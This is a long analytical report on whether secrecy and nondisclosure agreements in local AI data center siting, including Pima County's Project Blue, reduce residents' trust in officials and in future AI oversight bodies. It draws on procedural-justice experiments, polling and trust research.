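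A 2009 survey of 500 journal articles on procedural fairness found only 52 that experimentally changed the procedure, and just three of those measured whether people accepted the decision. Most of the other research related people's opinions of a procedure to their reactions, and those opinions depend partly on whether the decision went their way.

Esaiasson and colleagues therefore ran 28 experiments in Sweden, most of them with high school students. In 19 of them, people read about a policy, such as a ban on religious symbols in local schools, and said which result they wanted. They then read the decision and who had made it or how it was made. In the other nine, the researchers gave school classes real money, about $290 on average. Each class either donated the money to Doctors Without Borders or spent it on a party, and the researchers varied how the class reached its decision.

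Afterward, people rated how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept and comply with the decision. The table shows the change in the average rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, for four of the experiments.

| Fairer procedure tested | People | Fairness: effect of procedure | Fairness: effect of preferred result | Acceptance: effect of procedure | Acceptance: effect of preferred result |
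|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referendum instead of expert officials, on religious symbols | 312 adults | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Discussion before an expert decision, on the class's money | 118 students | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Neutral vote instead of one the organizers interfered with, on the class's money | 210 students | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Referendum instead of elected council, on a begging ban | 1,001 adults | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.42 |

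The experiment on expert decisions is the closest to a public hearing. Students who could discuss the choice beforehand rated the process 0.166 points fairer. Acceptance was 0.266 higher for each additional point of fairness, so the gain in fairness should have raised acceptance by 0.166 × 0.266, or about 0.044. A small effect in the opposite direction, unrelated to fairness, reduced the total to 0.015, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimate is imprecise, and a true effect of nearly 0.10 would also fit the data.

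Esaiasson and colleagues describe the effect of the result as about twice that of the procedure, but their own figures show a larger gap. Across the 27 main experiments, the simple average effect is 0.33 for getting the preferred result and 0.04 for the procedure, or about two points and a quarter of a point on the seven-point scale that people used.

People who got the result they wanted also rated the same procedure as fairer than people who didn't, and the difference was significant in 25 of the 27 main experiments. So a survey of angry residents after a data center vote will tend to overstate how much of their anger comes from the procedure.

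One reply to this objection is that most of the experiments tested mild differences between respectable procedures. A few hardly seem to involve fairness, such as choosing representatives by lottery instead of election. In the vote with interference, by contrast, the experimenters favored the option that had lost, so they made classes vote again. This reduced acceptance by 0.135, more than half the effect of losing. Of the 12 experiments that varied how a given type of decision was carried out, it was the only one with a significant total effect on acceptance. A town that discovers a secret deal is arguably in a similar position, because officials have interfered with a process that residents thought was open. However, none of the experiments tested concealment itself.

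Procedure also had a larger effect in Hankinson's wind turbine experiments than in the Swedish experiments, about half that of the outcome. This may be because Hankinson measured legitimacy, whereas the Swedish experiments measured acceptance of one decision.

Probably the most important reply is that accepting a decision is different from trusting the people who made it. Lind and Tyler concluded in 1988 that procedural justice has especially strong effects on attitudes toward institutions and authorities, compared with attitudes toward a particular result. Workplace studies fit this pattern. *The Effects of Organizational Justice* cites research linking fair procedures to trust in upper management and commitment to the organization. Esaiasson and colleagues allow that fair procedures may build trust in authorities over the long run, even if they don't lead people to accept a specific policy.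 The claim about AI oversight requires only that residents trust officials less, whether or not a fairer process would have made them accept the data center.

### Whether fair treatment is the cause

Critics doubt that the evidence shows unfair treatment reduces trust. In the *Annual Review of Law and Social Science* (2017), the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep reviewed research on the police and courts. The research consistently linked feeling fairly treated to seeing the police as more legitimate and, with a few exceptions, linked seeing the police as legitimate to being more likely to obey the law. But no one had established that changing how officers treat people changes those people's views or behavior.

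The cause could run the other way. In *Turning the corner on procedural justice theory*, Trinkner and colleagues (2019) suggest that people who already see the police as legitimate may judge the same treatment to be fairer. People who obey the law may also come to see the police more favorably. Similarly, residents who are angry about an NDA may have distrusted officials before they learned of it.

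In his 2017 reply, Tyler conceded that there was little research on policing itself, but argued that large bodies of research in social psychology and management made the theory plausible enough to act on. *Justice at the millennium* (2001), by Colquitt and colleagues, is one of the biggest reviews of the management research and pooled 183 studies of justice in organizations. It found that different kinds of justice overlap considerably but that each adds something to how fair people think they were treated. The review doesn't settle the question of cause, because pooling studies doesn't correct for a weakness that many of them share.

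Newer experiments have given Tyler's side more support. Posch's work included a randomized trial in Scotland and several experiments with people recruited online in the United States and Britain, and most of the causal evidence was consistent with the theory. Feeling a duty to obey the police affected compliance with the law, while believing that the police share one's values affected willingness to cooperate. But in much of the recent research, participants imagine an encounter with an officer. *Assessing the causal mechanisms underlying procedural justice theory in the Netherlands* (2026) warns that this approach has important limitations.

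In *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, Nagin and Telep (2020) updated their review and reached a similar conclusion about crime. They found encouraging evidence that community policing with elements of procedural justice improves people's views of the police. Their deeper objection is that people form their views of authority over a lifetime, from family, community and history, so a few encounters with officers can't change them much. They also note that laws against violence and theft have enduring legitimacy, so respectful policing can do little to make people more willing to obey them.

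If a lifetime of influences shapes trust, as that objection holds, one data center should not change residents' trust in AI oversight much. But a siting fight can last for months and involve many meetings, and it may be a resident's first serious dealing with the county board. It could therefore affect the resident's trust more than one traffic stop affects a driver's opinion of the police.

The point about crime applies less well to AI oversight. Nearly everyone thinks murder is wrong, whatever they think of the police, but few people have firm moral views on how a government should test AI models before release. Public opinion of the regulator could therefore matter more. Tyler notes that many Americans see nothing immoral in breaking some laws, such as those on parking or copying software. They could see new AI rules the same way.

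### What a fairer siting process could change

The main effect of an open process would probably be to make the decision seem fairer. In the four Swedish experiments in the table, a better procedure raised perceived fairness by 0.10 to 0.29 on a 0-to-1 scale. An early hearing that disclosed the main facts might have an effect in that range, as long as residents believed that the officials had not already decided.

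Openness would do much less for acceptance of the data center. An increase of between 0 and 0.10 seems plausible, or at most about half a point on a seven-point question. Most residents who oppose the project would still oppose it. The benefit could be somewhat larger where officials would otherwise have misled people, as the vote with interference suggests.

The effect on trust in the officials who decided matters most for AI oversight, but none of these studies gives a good estimate of it. Given Lind and Tyler's conclusion and Hankinson's results, it is probably larger than the effect on acceptance, though probably still smaller than the effect of getting the preferred decision. A single project may not have a lasting effect on people whose opinion of government is already settled.

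The way officials make a decision is most likely to affect the reactions of residents without strong feelings about the project. Esaiasson and colleagues cite survey experiments by Timothy Earle and Michael Siegrist in Switzerland and the United States, in which procedure made no difference to people's reactions when the issue was important to them. They also cite work by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, who argue that procedure matters little to people with strong moral convictions about the result. A better hearing is therefore unlikely to persuade a family whose farm borders the site. It has a better chance with someone across the county who has no firm opinion on data centers, though that person is also less likely to notice how officials made the decision.

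Esaiasson and colleagues found no sign in their data that a fair process matters more to losers than to winners. If that holds for data center decisions, officials could lose some goodwill through secrecy even among residents who are pleased with the outcome.

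## Whether secrecy drives opposition to data centers

Residents who fight data centers often complain about secrecy, but also about water, electricity bills and noise. They might have fought just as hard if officials had told them everything at the start. If so, canceled projects and local bans are poor evidence that secrecy has damaged trust, though secrecy could still damage trust without adding to opposition.

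### The scale of the opposition

In March 2026, 71% of American adults opposed building AI data centers in their area, including 48% who strongly opposed it, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. By comparison, 53% opposed a nuclear power plant nearby, and that figure has never passed 63% since Gallup first asked in 2001. Opposition to data centers also seems to have grown during 2026, rising 12 points in four months to 61% in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply*.

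An earlier poll found much less opposition. In November 2025, about 40% of 1,000 Americans supported data centers in their areas and 32% opposed them, according to Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026). Opinion may have changed over the winter, but the questions also differed. Gallup asked about data centers for artificial intelligence. Almost everyone it polled took a side, while more than a quarter of people in the earlier poll did not.

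Local governments have acted on this opposition, adopting 603 moratoriums and other restrictions in 445 counties by October 2026, 534 of them in 2026 alone (Miklian 2026, *Data Center Constructions in the United States*). In 256 of those counties, Miklian's records contained no data center project when the first restriction passed. Some of these counties may have had unannounced projects, but most of their councils were probably reacting to news from elsewhere, in which case secrecy about a local project can't explain the restrictions.

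On November 3, 2026, voters favored limits on data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments. Of the 27 restrictive measures that passed, 17 were full or partial bans. Only two gave voters a say over later projects. One of them, in Janesville, Wisconsin, requires a public vote on a proposed data center site if the development costs more than $450 million. Officials there had signed a nondisclosure agreement.

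Measures like Janesville's might be more common if people mainly objected to how officials decide. But voters can choose only among the measures on the ballot, and a ban may also appeal to someone who no longer trusts officials to negotiate.

### How often opponents mention secrecy

Koyama and colleagues give the most specific estimate of how much of the opposition concerns secrecy. They collected 798 Reddit posts about data centers, with 102,328 comments, and sorted the arguments against data centers into four themes. "Resource consumption and scarcity" made up 42.8% and "contested siting processes and secrecy" 34.2%. The rest was mostly political opposition and complaints about who benefits and who pays.

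The researchers had a language model, DeepSeek v3.1, label each post as for, against or neutral and explain its choice in a sentence or two. It labeled 243 posts as against. They then turned the model's explanations into lists of numbers, so that explanations with similar meanings had similar numbers, and used an algorithm to group them. Ten runs produced the same four groups. The model then summarized each group's theme.

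The 34.2% therefore refers to 83 of the 243 posts. The researchers did not sort the 102,328 comments this way. The figure is also not a share of residents, and Reddit's users differ from the people who live near data centers.

The label "secrecy" also fits this group of posts loosely. Its most characteristic words include "power", "electricity", "city", "grid", "planning" and "tax", none of which refers to secrecy. In the post that the researchers chose to represent the group, the writer complains that New Brunswick's government was planning a power-hungry data center while warning residents about blackouts. This accuses the government of inconsistency more than concealment. The share of posts that are about secrecy is probably well below 34.2%.

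The method may also have missed some complaints about secrecy. The model was instructed to count worries about resources, money or health as opposition, but it had no such instruction about secrecy, so it may have labeled a post that complained only about an NDA as neutral. One of the three news stories behind the most popular opposing posts did involve secrecy, though its headline also mentioned power use. It described a Wyoming data center that would use five times as much power as the state's residents, "but no one knows who is using it."

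Heatmap, a news outlet that tracks disputes over energy projects and data centers, reports that a lack of transparency consistently ranks among opponents' top five concerns. This is better evidence that the complaint is common, because it comes from disputes over actual projects. But the complaint ranks that high whether or not a project goes ahead, so the ranking isn't evidence that secrecy helps opponents win.

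### Late announcements

Secrecy could also weaken opposition by leaving residents too little time to act. Miklian matched 2,191 data center projects to local restrictions to see when counties adopted their first restriction. Thirty-three counties did so within six months of their first project announcement, nine in the next six months, and 12 in the year after that. In each of the first six months, the chance of a first restriction was 1.76 percentage points higher than in other counties in the same calendar month, which adds up to about 10 extra counties in every 100. In the following six months, the increase was only 0.38 points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

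Miklian also concludes that these early restrictions are the most likely to stop construction, but the evidence for this is weaker. By October 2026, developers had started building 16% of the projects in counties with early restrictions and 47% of the others. Most of the projects in the first group had been public for less than a year, so their developers had less time to start. After Miklian adjusted for announcement date and reported size, the gap shrank to about 8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 17 points lower to 2 points higher. Also, 10 of the 24 canceled projects in counties with early restrictions were canceled before the restriction passed, so they failed for other reasons.

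Miklian measures time from when a project becomes public, so a project officials hid for two years and one they announced at once both start at month zero. Whether secrecy helps a developer depends on why restrictions become rarer over time. If councils act early because the news is fresh, a developer gains little by delaying it. But if restrictions stop working once a developer has its permits, doing most of the preparation in private leaves residents much less time to act.

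Some evidence suggests that a permit application can protect a project from later restrictions. When Birmingham, Alabama, paused applications for large data centers in March 2026, two projects already in permitting could continue under the old rules. Independence, Missouri, also exempted a project that was already under review. Miklian found that construction had begun on only one of 39 projects where the county adopted an early restriction before any recorded protest, compared with 17 of 71 where protest came first. Miklian suggests that a permit application may give residents something definite to organize against while also exempting the project from a moratorium on new applications. Early secrecy may therefore let a project advance until a restriction would no longer stop it, though nobody has measured how often this happens.

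Local news offers a rough test of whether learning about a project earlier helps its opponents. By the month a project entered Miklian's records, journalists had covered it in 60% of the counties with three or more local news outlets, but in only 40% of the rest. Miklian also found stories in 15 counties that gave notice of when officials would meet or vote on the project, typically 12 days ahead, and residents took part in 11 of those counties.

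Miklian writes that a lack of local news made residents less likely to resist successfully, but the counts in the paper don't support this. In the five months after the announcement month, 11 of 82 counties with early coverage adopted a restriction, compared with 10 of 82 without it. With so few counties, a real difference of 10 percentage points in either direction would be hard to detect. Miklian did find protests in more counties with early coverage (22 of 95) than without it (9 of 96), but protests are also easier to find where journalists write about them.

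### Project Blue

In 2023, Pima County, Arizona, signed an NDA with Amazon Web Services about Project Blue, a data center near Tucson. The county agreed to hide Amazon's role for five years or until the project was finished, according to AZ Luminaria's *Pima County NDA confirms Amazon is behind Project Blue data center* (2025). It also agreed not to tell even its own staff who the user was unless the law required it, and to give the company 10 days' warning before answering a records request. Tucson's mayor met the project's leaders that year but says she didn't know it was a data center.

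The public heard almost nothing until late spring 2025. On June 17, Pima County's elected supervisors voted 3–2 to sell 290 acres to the developer, Beale Infrastructure, for a $3.6 billion campus (Pima County, *Supervisors approve billion-dollar development deal with data center provider*, 2025). The supervisors also lacked complete information when they voted, according to Tucson Spotlight's *Secrecy around Project Blue prompts calls for NDA limits*. Matt Heinz, who voted for the sale, later told AZ Luminaria (2025) that he had been under an NDA he didn't know existed.

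Amazon's name became public in July only because the county administrator released a 2023 memo to AZ Luminaria, which county officials said was a mistake. Nikki Lee, the Tucson council member for the area, had seen a draft development agreement in May but couldn't discuss it publicly until July. Vivek Bharathan, who helped organize the opposition, said officials trusted "a process that's engineered to betray us."

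Beale wanted the city to annex the land so that the data center could use city water. On August 6, the council voted unanimously to end the talks. Its members gave mixed reasons, according to AZ Luminaria's *Tucson City Council rejects Project Blue amid intense community pressure* (2025). Lee said the project "got off on the wrong foot" and that the way companies build data centers isn't sustainable. Another member was most concerned that customers would end up paying for part of the power supply. The Arizona Daily Star reported that the data centers would have been the largest customer of both the electric and water utilities. The council could easily have rejected a project of that size even if it had been negotiated openly.

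Learning about the secrecy led the county supervisors to change their rules for NDAs, but it did not change any of their votes on the data center. They tightened the NDA rules in September 2025. Beale announced that it would go ahead without the city, using a cooling system that needs little water. On December 16 the supervisors approved a binding agreement with Beale by 3–2, and Tucson Spotlight's *Project Blue secures Pima County approval in narrow board vote* lists the same members on each side as in June. Heinz had criticized the NDA but still voted for the project. Jennifer Allen, who had also criticized it, voted against the project both times.

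Residents who spoke against the project in December still raised water use and electricity rates, even though Beale had promised to use much less water. Many also objected that they didn't know who would use the data center after Amazon and Meta backed out. The early secrecy may have made Beale's new promises harder to believe, but residents also had reason to doubt a developer that could not yet name a customer. The site is now under construction, and Beale says the first phase could be finished by the end of 2028 (Kunichoff, 2026, *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply*).

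### The case that costs explain the opposition

When Gallup asked about building a data center locally, 71% of respondents opposed it, though the question did not mention an NDA, a shell company or a hidden plan. This is the best reason to doubt that secrecy drives opposition. Secrecy could add to the opposition, but it is unlikely to explain most of it.

Gallup also asked people in April to explain their views in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned resource use, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% energy. About a fifth worried about quality of life, and a similar share about economic costs such as higher bills. Another 14% expressed generally negative views of AI, according to The Washington Times (2026). Secrecy doesn't appear in Gallup's account of the answers. In a separate survey, the words opponents used most were "water", "resources" and "environment", according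 to the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project*.

The November 2025 poll, designed by Harvard political scientist Stephen Ansolabehere, asked how a data center would affect electricity prices, pollution, jobs, economic growth and quality of life. Those who expected lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support a data center than those who expected higher ones. When Ansolabehere controlled for the other beliefs, the link between price expectations and support weakened by about half. The perceived effect on quality of life was nearly three times as important as any other factor, according to the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026).

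Electricity was also the top environmental concern about data centers in a March 2026 California Institute of Technology survey of 2,187 Americans. More than 45% named it as their biggest concern, and 27% named water (Clark, Halsey and Alvarez, 2026, *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans*).

Experiments give firmer evidence that a project's drawbacks matter, because the researchers decide what each person reads. Heering and Voeten ran a conjoint experiment in Germany, a type of survey in which people judge imaginary projects whose features vary at random. Support depended strongly on the operator's nationality, the energy source, and the local environmental and economic effects. Because the operator matters, an NDA that covers the company's name may hide a fact that would change people's minds. In that case, some of the opposition after the name is disclosed is opposition to the company.

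These studies are strong evidence that a project's costs and other features are enough to produce widespread opposition, but much weaker evidence that secrecy adds nothing. Ansolabehere's list of effects did not include how officials made the decision, and the Caltech question covered only the environment. Gallup's respondents could give any reason, but they were imagining a future data center, so they had no particular official to accuse of hiding it.

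"Quality of life" is also a vague explanation. Someone who dislikes a project for any reason will probably say it would make the area worse to live in, so the answer may largely restate the opposition. Money doesn't seem to overcome the opposition either, since a majority of the 2,500 registered voters in an October 2026 Heatmap survey said they would not accept a data center nearby for a one-time payment of any size. These voters may have strong feelings about their town, or they may be judging the AI industry, as the National Security Institute found in its comparison with other facilities. They may also distrust whoever is offering the money.

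### Why secrecy and cost are hard to separate

Developers have more reason to keep large projects secret, because they must buy more land and have more to lose to a rival. Large projects also need more water and power, which causes opposition of its own. A simple comparison of secret and open projects would therefore overstate the effect of secrecy.

A survey could find more opposition to secret projects than to open ones even if secrecy had no effect, because officials might hide more of the large projects. Suppose half of all projects are large and half are small, and that 70% of residents oppose each large project and 40% oppose each small one, whether or not officials kept it secret. If officials hide 80% of the large projects and 20% of the small ones, average opposition is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 40, or 64%, for the hidden projects. For the open projects it is 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 40, or 46%.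 The survey would find an 18-point gap that comes entirely from project size.

Opposition can also cause secrecy. Ginny Marcille-Kerslake, an organizer in Pennsylvania with the advocacy group Food & Water Watch, told Heatmap that openness doesn't help developers "because what they're building is not wanted." Heatmap's reporter wasn't fully convinced, since technology companies have long kept their plans private to protect trade secrets. But officials may well expect opposition. Miklian cites Rauh, Reece and Simko (2026), in *Local community opposition to data centers is clear and growing*, as evidence that residents who speak at public meetings tend to support data centers less than local officials do. If officials are most secretive where they expect the most opposition, secret projects will meet more of it even if nobody minds the secrecy.

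Researchers could reduce these problems by comparing projects of similar size in similar places, but they should not adjust for everything residents believe about a project's drawbacks. Officials often hide the drawbacks themselves, such as how much water a data center will use. Residents without that figure may assume the worst, and they may not believe the figure when officials release it. Secrecy would then increase opposition by making the drawbacks seem larger. An analysis that adjusted for beliefs about drawbacks, as Ansolabehere's did, would attribute that effect to the drawbacks rather than to secrecy.

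### A study that could separate them

A survey experiment could describe the same data center to everyone while varying its costs and the secrecy independently. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, would read that it will noticeably raise water and power bills, and the other half that it will barely change them. Within each half, some would read that officials announced the project as soon as the company contacted them, and others that officials signed an NDA and told residents only after signing the main contracts. All of these respondents would see confirmed figures for water and power, so they wouldn't have to guess. Additional groups could read the open and secret versions without the figures. If secrecy increased opposition mainly in those groups, it would probably be because secrecy makes people expect higher costs.

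If about half of people oppose the project when officials are open about it, researchers would need about 1,600 people reading each version, or 3,200 in total, to have a good chance of detecting a five-point effect of secrecy. They would need about four times as many to detect a five-point difference in secrecy's effect between costly and cheap projects. They should ask about trust in local officials separately from support for the project, because Pima County's supervisors turned against the NDAs without changing their votes.

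People may react differently to a real project in their own town, so researchers would also need cases in which secrecy changed for reasons unrelated to local opinion. Microsoft's promise to stop using NDAs with local governments comes fairly close, because it applies to every town. Researchers could compare the change in opposition to Microsoft's projects after the promise with the change for Amazon and Google projects of similar size. However, Microsoft also pledged in January 2026 to seek electricity rates that keep its costs off household bills, as Koyama and colleagues note. Either promise could explain a drop in opposition.

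Pima County offers a smaller comparison, between one secret project and one public one. Its 2025 rules require officials to name the company before any vote and limit new NDAs to two years, but they did not cover agreements the county had already signed. *Another secret data center* (Ferguson, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a proposed data center near the town of Sahuarita was still being kept secret under an NDA from early 2025. Another developer was openly discussing plans for a 200-acre site on the edge of the same community. Two projects are too few to settle the question, but if the secret one becomes public, researchers could ask the same residents about both.

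## How distrust spreads from one institution to another

A resident who learns that her county kept a data center secret has a reason to distrust the county. The agency that later tests AI models will have different staff and will have played no part in the deal, and it may not exist yet. The secrecy can reduce trust in that agency only if people take the county's conduct as evidence about the agency. Researchers have looked for this kind of trust spillover in public health programs and nuclear regulation, but the evidence for AI is indirect.

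### Distrust of officials and distrust of the system

In *A Re-assessment of the Concept of Political Support* (1975), the political scientist David Easton distinguished specific support, which people give to the officials in power for what they do, from diffuse support, which they give to the system of government itself. Diffuse support should change slowly, because it works as a reserve of goodwill that lets people put up with bad officials. A voter can want every county supervisor out of office and still think county government works.

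If specific and diffuse support were fully separate, voters might remove the supervisors over a secret deal without any harm to a later AI agency. Easton worried that the separation could break down. Writing soon after the Watergate scandal forced Richard Nixon to resign, he asked whether Americans were moving from distrust of one president to distrust of all presidents.

Evidence from the same years suggests that the separation is only partial. *Dynamics of Political Support-Alienation* used two rounds of a survey of West Germans, conducted between 1974 and 1976, to test whether adults' attitudes toward the system resist change because they form early in life. It found no support for that idea. Attitudes toward the system responded to people's satisfaction with the government's performance.

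Distrust would probably spread more easily to a new AI agency than to an old one. A new agency has no record yet, so people have to judge it by what they think of government in general, or of whatever institution it reminds them of. With an older regulator, people can weigh its record against the bad example of a county board.

### Which part of trust secrecy damages

Surveys have linked trust in the people who manage risks to more than a dozen qualities, from expertise to sympathy. Eiser and White (2006) argue in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* that these reduce to two or three. They cite a similar scheme by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in which trust depends on ability, benevolence and integrity. For a public body, that means knowing what it is doing, caring about the people who depend on it, and being honest.

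Secrecy most obviously damages perceived integrity, especially when officials mislead people as well as withhold information, as the commissioner in Calvert County did. It also damages perceived benevolence. When residents find out that an NDA obliged their county to warn a company about records requests, they can reasonably conclude that officials put the company first. Perceived ability suffers least, though a supervisor who votes while under an NDA he didn't know existed, as happened in Pima County, does not look competent.

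An AI oversight agency can answer doubts about its ability by hiring good engineers and publishing its methods, but it can't so easily answer doubts about its honesty, because much of what its inspectors see will be confidential. Doubts about honesty also seem more likely to spread from one institution to another. A resident who learns that her county board didn't understand groundwater has almost no reason to doubt federal engineers, but if she thinks a technology company talked the board into keeping quiet, she may expect similar companies to try the same thing with the agency.

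### Losing trust and regaining it

Even a small spillover of distrust would matter if trust were very hard to rebuild. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that it is. His asymmetry principle holds that trust is much easier to destroy than to create (Slovic, 1993, *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*).

Slovic and his colleagues gave 103 people 45 invented news items about a nuclear power plant, some good and some bad, and asked how much each would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers. One item was that the plant kept good records, and another was that it kept poor ones. Bad news had the larger effect. When Eiser and White reanalyzed the answers on a scale from −7 to +7, bad news lowered trust by 4.73 points on average and good news raised it by 3.07.

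Several items concerned secrecy. People said they would lose more trust if the plant covered up a problem or falsified its records than if it denied the public access to records, and a lack of public hearings would matter less still. Learning that there was no evidence of withheld information would barely raise their trust. If residents judge a council the same way, it would lose much more trust by lying than it could gain by hiding nothing.

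People were predicting how they would react to imaginary news, and they may react differently to real news. The good and bad items also weren't matched in importance. The bad news that records were falsified is more serious than the good news that managers live near the plant.

Critics have found several conditions under which the asymmetry shrinks or disappears. Eiser and White sorted Slovic's items into single events, such as an accident, and standing policies, such as careful training. Bad events moved trust about twice as much as good events (5.10 points against 2.50), but the gap between bad and good policies was much smaller (4.35 against 3.64). In a follow-up study designed to test this, good and bad policies had practically equal effects. A secret land deal is a bad event. On this evidence, a policy such as Pima County's later limits on NDAs should win back more trust than a single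 good event such as a well-run hearing.

The asymmetry also depends on what people already think of the industry. Eiser and White report an experiment in which people read about the same 12 events, set in either the nuclear or the pharmaceutical industry. Bad news had more effect than good news for the nuclear industry, but less for the pharmaceutical industry, which people viewed less negatively.

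Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found a similar pattern in a survey of 396 people in Britain about genetically modified (GM) food. Overall, negative events affected trust more than positive ones. But people with clear views for or against GM food interpreted events to fit those views. Bad news counted for more only among people in the middle, which suggests that the overall asymmetry came partly from the number of people who already disliked GM food. Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002), in *New Information and Social Trust*, also found in two surveys that both the kind of news and people's initial trust mattered.

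Trust can also recover faster than Slovic's asymmetry principle implies. *Trust in Biotechnology Risk Managers* reports that British trust in the people managing biotechnology's risks fell between 1996 and 1999, as expected after a run of bad news, but then rose sharply by 2002. However, dislike of an industry doesn't fully explain the asymmetry. In *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organisations*, Conchie and Burns (2008) found results consistent with it when they asked 393 student nurses about risks at work.

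AI is closer to nuclear power than to pharmaceuticals in this respect. In the summer of 2026, 39% of Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade and 18% expected a positive one, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center. Bad news about AI projects therefore probably counts for more than good news. It should reduce trust most among people who haven't made up their minds, since committed opponents had little trust to lose.

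### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, helps separate what people learn about the council from what they conclude about a regulator. The numbers below are illustrative and don't come from any survey.

Suppose a resident thinks there is a 60% chance that her council is trustworthy. She also believes that 50% of trustworthy councils sign nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) for data centers, as do 80% of untrustworthy ones. Out of 1,000 such councils, 600 would be trustworthy, and 300 of those would sign. Of the 400 untrustworthy councils, 320 would sign. That makes 620 councils that sign, of which 300, or about 48%, are trustworthy. If she learns that her council signed an NDA, her trust in it should fall from 60% to about 48%.

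Her trust in a future AI regulator depends on how closely she thinks it is connected to the council. Suppose she believes the regulator has a 0.7 chance of being trustworthy if the council is, and a 0.5 chance if it isn't. The news lowers her trust in the council from 0.60 to 0.48. Her trust in the regulator falls much less, from 0.62 (0.60 × 0.7 + 0.40 × 0.5) to about 0.60 (0.48 × 0.7 + 0.52 × 0.5).

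If she sees a much stronger link, with chances of 0.9 and 0.3, the same news lowers her trust in the regulator from 0.66 to 0.59. The regulator's loss of trust equals the council's loss multiplied by the gap between the two chances. The council loses about 0.12, so the regulator loses about 0.02 when the link is weak (0.12 × 0.2) and 0.07 when it is strong (0.12 × 0.6).

The table adds two other pieces of news, again with made-up numbers.

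| What the resident learns | Trustworthy councils that do this | Untrustworthy councils that do this | Trust in council | Trust in regulator, weak link | Trust in regulator, strong link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| The council signed an NDA | 50% | 80% | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| The council signed an NDA, and nearly all councils do | 75% | 80% | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
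| The council lied to residents | 5% | 30% | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.42 |

A routine NDA is weak evidence of whether a council is trustworthy, because good and bad councils sign them at nearly the same rate. In Virginia, where Bonds and Newby found NDAs in 25 of 31 localities, a well-informed resident should hardly think less of her county for signing one. A lie is far stronger evidence, because few trustworthy councils would tell one.

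Most residents aren't well informed about NDAs, though, and their reaction depends on what they believe is normal. Someone who assumes only 20% of trustworthy councils sign them would lower her trust in the council from 0.60 to 0.27. Officials who say they sign NDAs with all sorts of businesses are in effect asking her to correct that assumption, and she should if what they say is true.

But learning that NDAs are routine could make a resident trust the regulator less. The arithmetic leaves this out because it assumes that an NDA affects her view of the regulator only through her view of the council. If she discovers that almost every council signs NDAs, she may stop blaming her own and conclude that technology companies can get secrecy from any government they deal with. She would then distrust the system rather than particular officials, as Easton feared. She has little reason to expect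 the same of an AI agency if she thinks her council was weak or greedy, but good reason to if she thinks the companies are too powerful for anyone to resist.

### Whom people blame

In the most relevant experiment on how people connect data centers with AI, the University of Virginia compared data centers with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. The university's National Security Institute concluded that people weigh the pros and cons of the other three facilities, but with data centers they "are passing judgment on the AI industry at large."

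If that is right, people already see a local data center as part of something national, which makes a strong link between trust in the council and trust in an AI regulator more plausible. But the researchers varied the facility, not people's attitudes toward AI, so the explanation for the difference is partly interpretation. Judging the AI industry is also different from judging the government bodies that would oversee it.

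Ansolabehere concluded the opposite from his November 2025 poll, that people judge data centers "the way they judge other big industrial projects nearby." On a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support), data centers scored 0.51, compared with 0.37 for petrochemical plants, 0.57 for car factories and 0.61 for warehouses, the Salata Institute reports. However, none of the effects he asked about concerned AI, so his poll could not have detected a judgment about it. Attitudes have also hardened since. By August 2026, data centers had become the least popular kind of development in a poll for ITIF, a technology policy think tank, according to its *Data Centers Are Americans' Least Favored Form of Development*.

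Milltown Partners' *Behind the Backlash* (2026), a survey of 6,872 registered voters, supports the Virginia interpretation. People's attitudes toward AI and large technology companies predicted opposition to data centers better than living near one did, according to RCPmag's *Survey Finds AI Skepticism Is Fueling Opposition to New Data Center Projects*. Milltown is a public affairs firm that advises leading AI labs. It recruited voters from online panels in May and included extra voters from five states with data center projects, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). In this sample, 38% would support a data center near home and 34% would oppose it, but 49% favored a moratorium on new construction and 16% opposed one.

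Only 8% of opponents in the survey know of a data center near their home, but the share is also 8% among all the voters surveyed, according to *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* (Bove, 2026). Opponents are therefore about as likely as anyone else to know of one. This weakens the opponents' figure, the most widely quoted from the survey, which was reported in headlines as proof that the backlash has little to do with neighbors. The Pew Research Center also estimates that 38% of Americans have at least one data center within five miles, so many people live near one without realizing it.

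Living near a data center is also a poor measure of exposure to a secret deal. Most existing data centers are in cities, and many people live near one without having gone through a fight over it. The Milltown survey suggests that most opponents have no project nearby to be angry about. If secrecy has affected their trust, they probably learned about it from the news. People who only read about a deal in another state have no council of their own to blame, so they may be more inclined to blame companies or government as a whole.

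Third Way found that kind of blame among the 100 swing voters in its online focus group. It attributed their opposition to data centers more to distrust of large corporations and government than to AI. A slight majority opposed data centers even if the facilities used no water and passed no electricity costs on to customers. The participants watched testimony by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and most found him neither persuasive nor truthful. One said he was "selling his own medicine." Most were open to new data centers if they believed their communities would get the promised benefits.

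A focus group of this size can't show how common such views are, and Third Way describes the findings as only directional. The organizers also chose what the participants watched, including an argument between a data center investor and one of his critics. An hour of hearing from businesspeople may lead a group to discuss whether businesspeople can be believed. The result is still compatible with Milltown's finding, which combines attitudes toward AI with attitudes toward large technology companies, so a voter who distrusts the companies would fit both.

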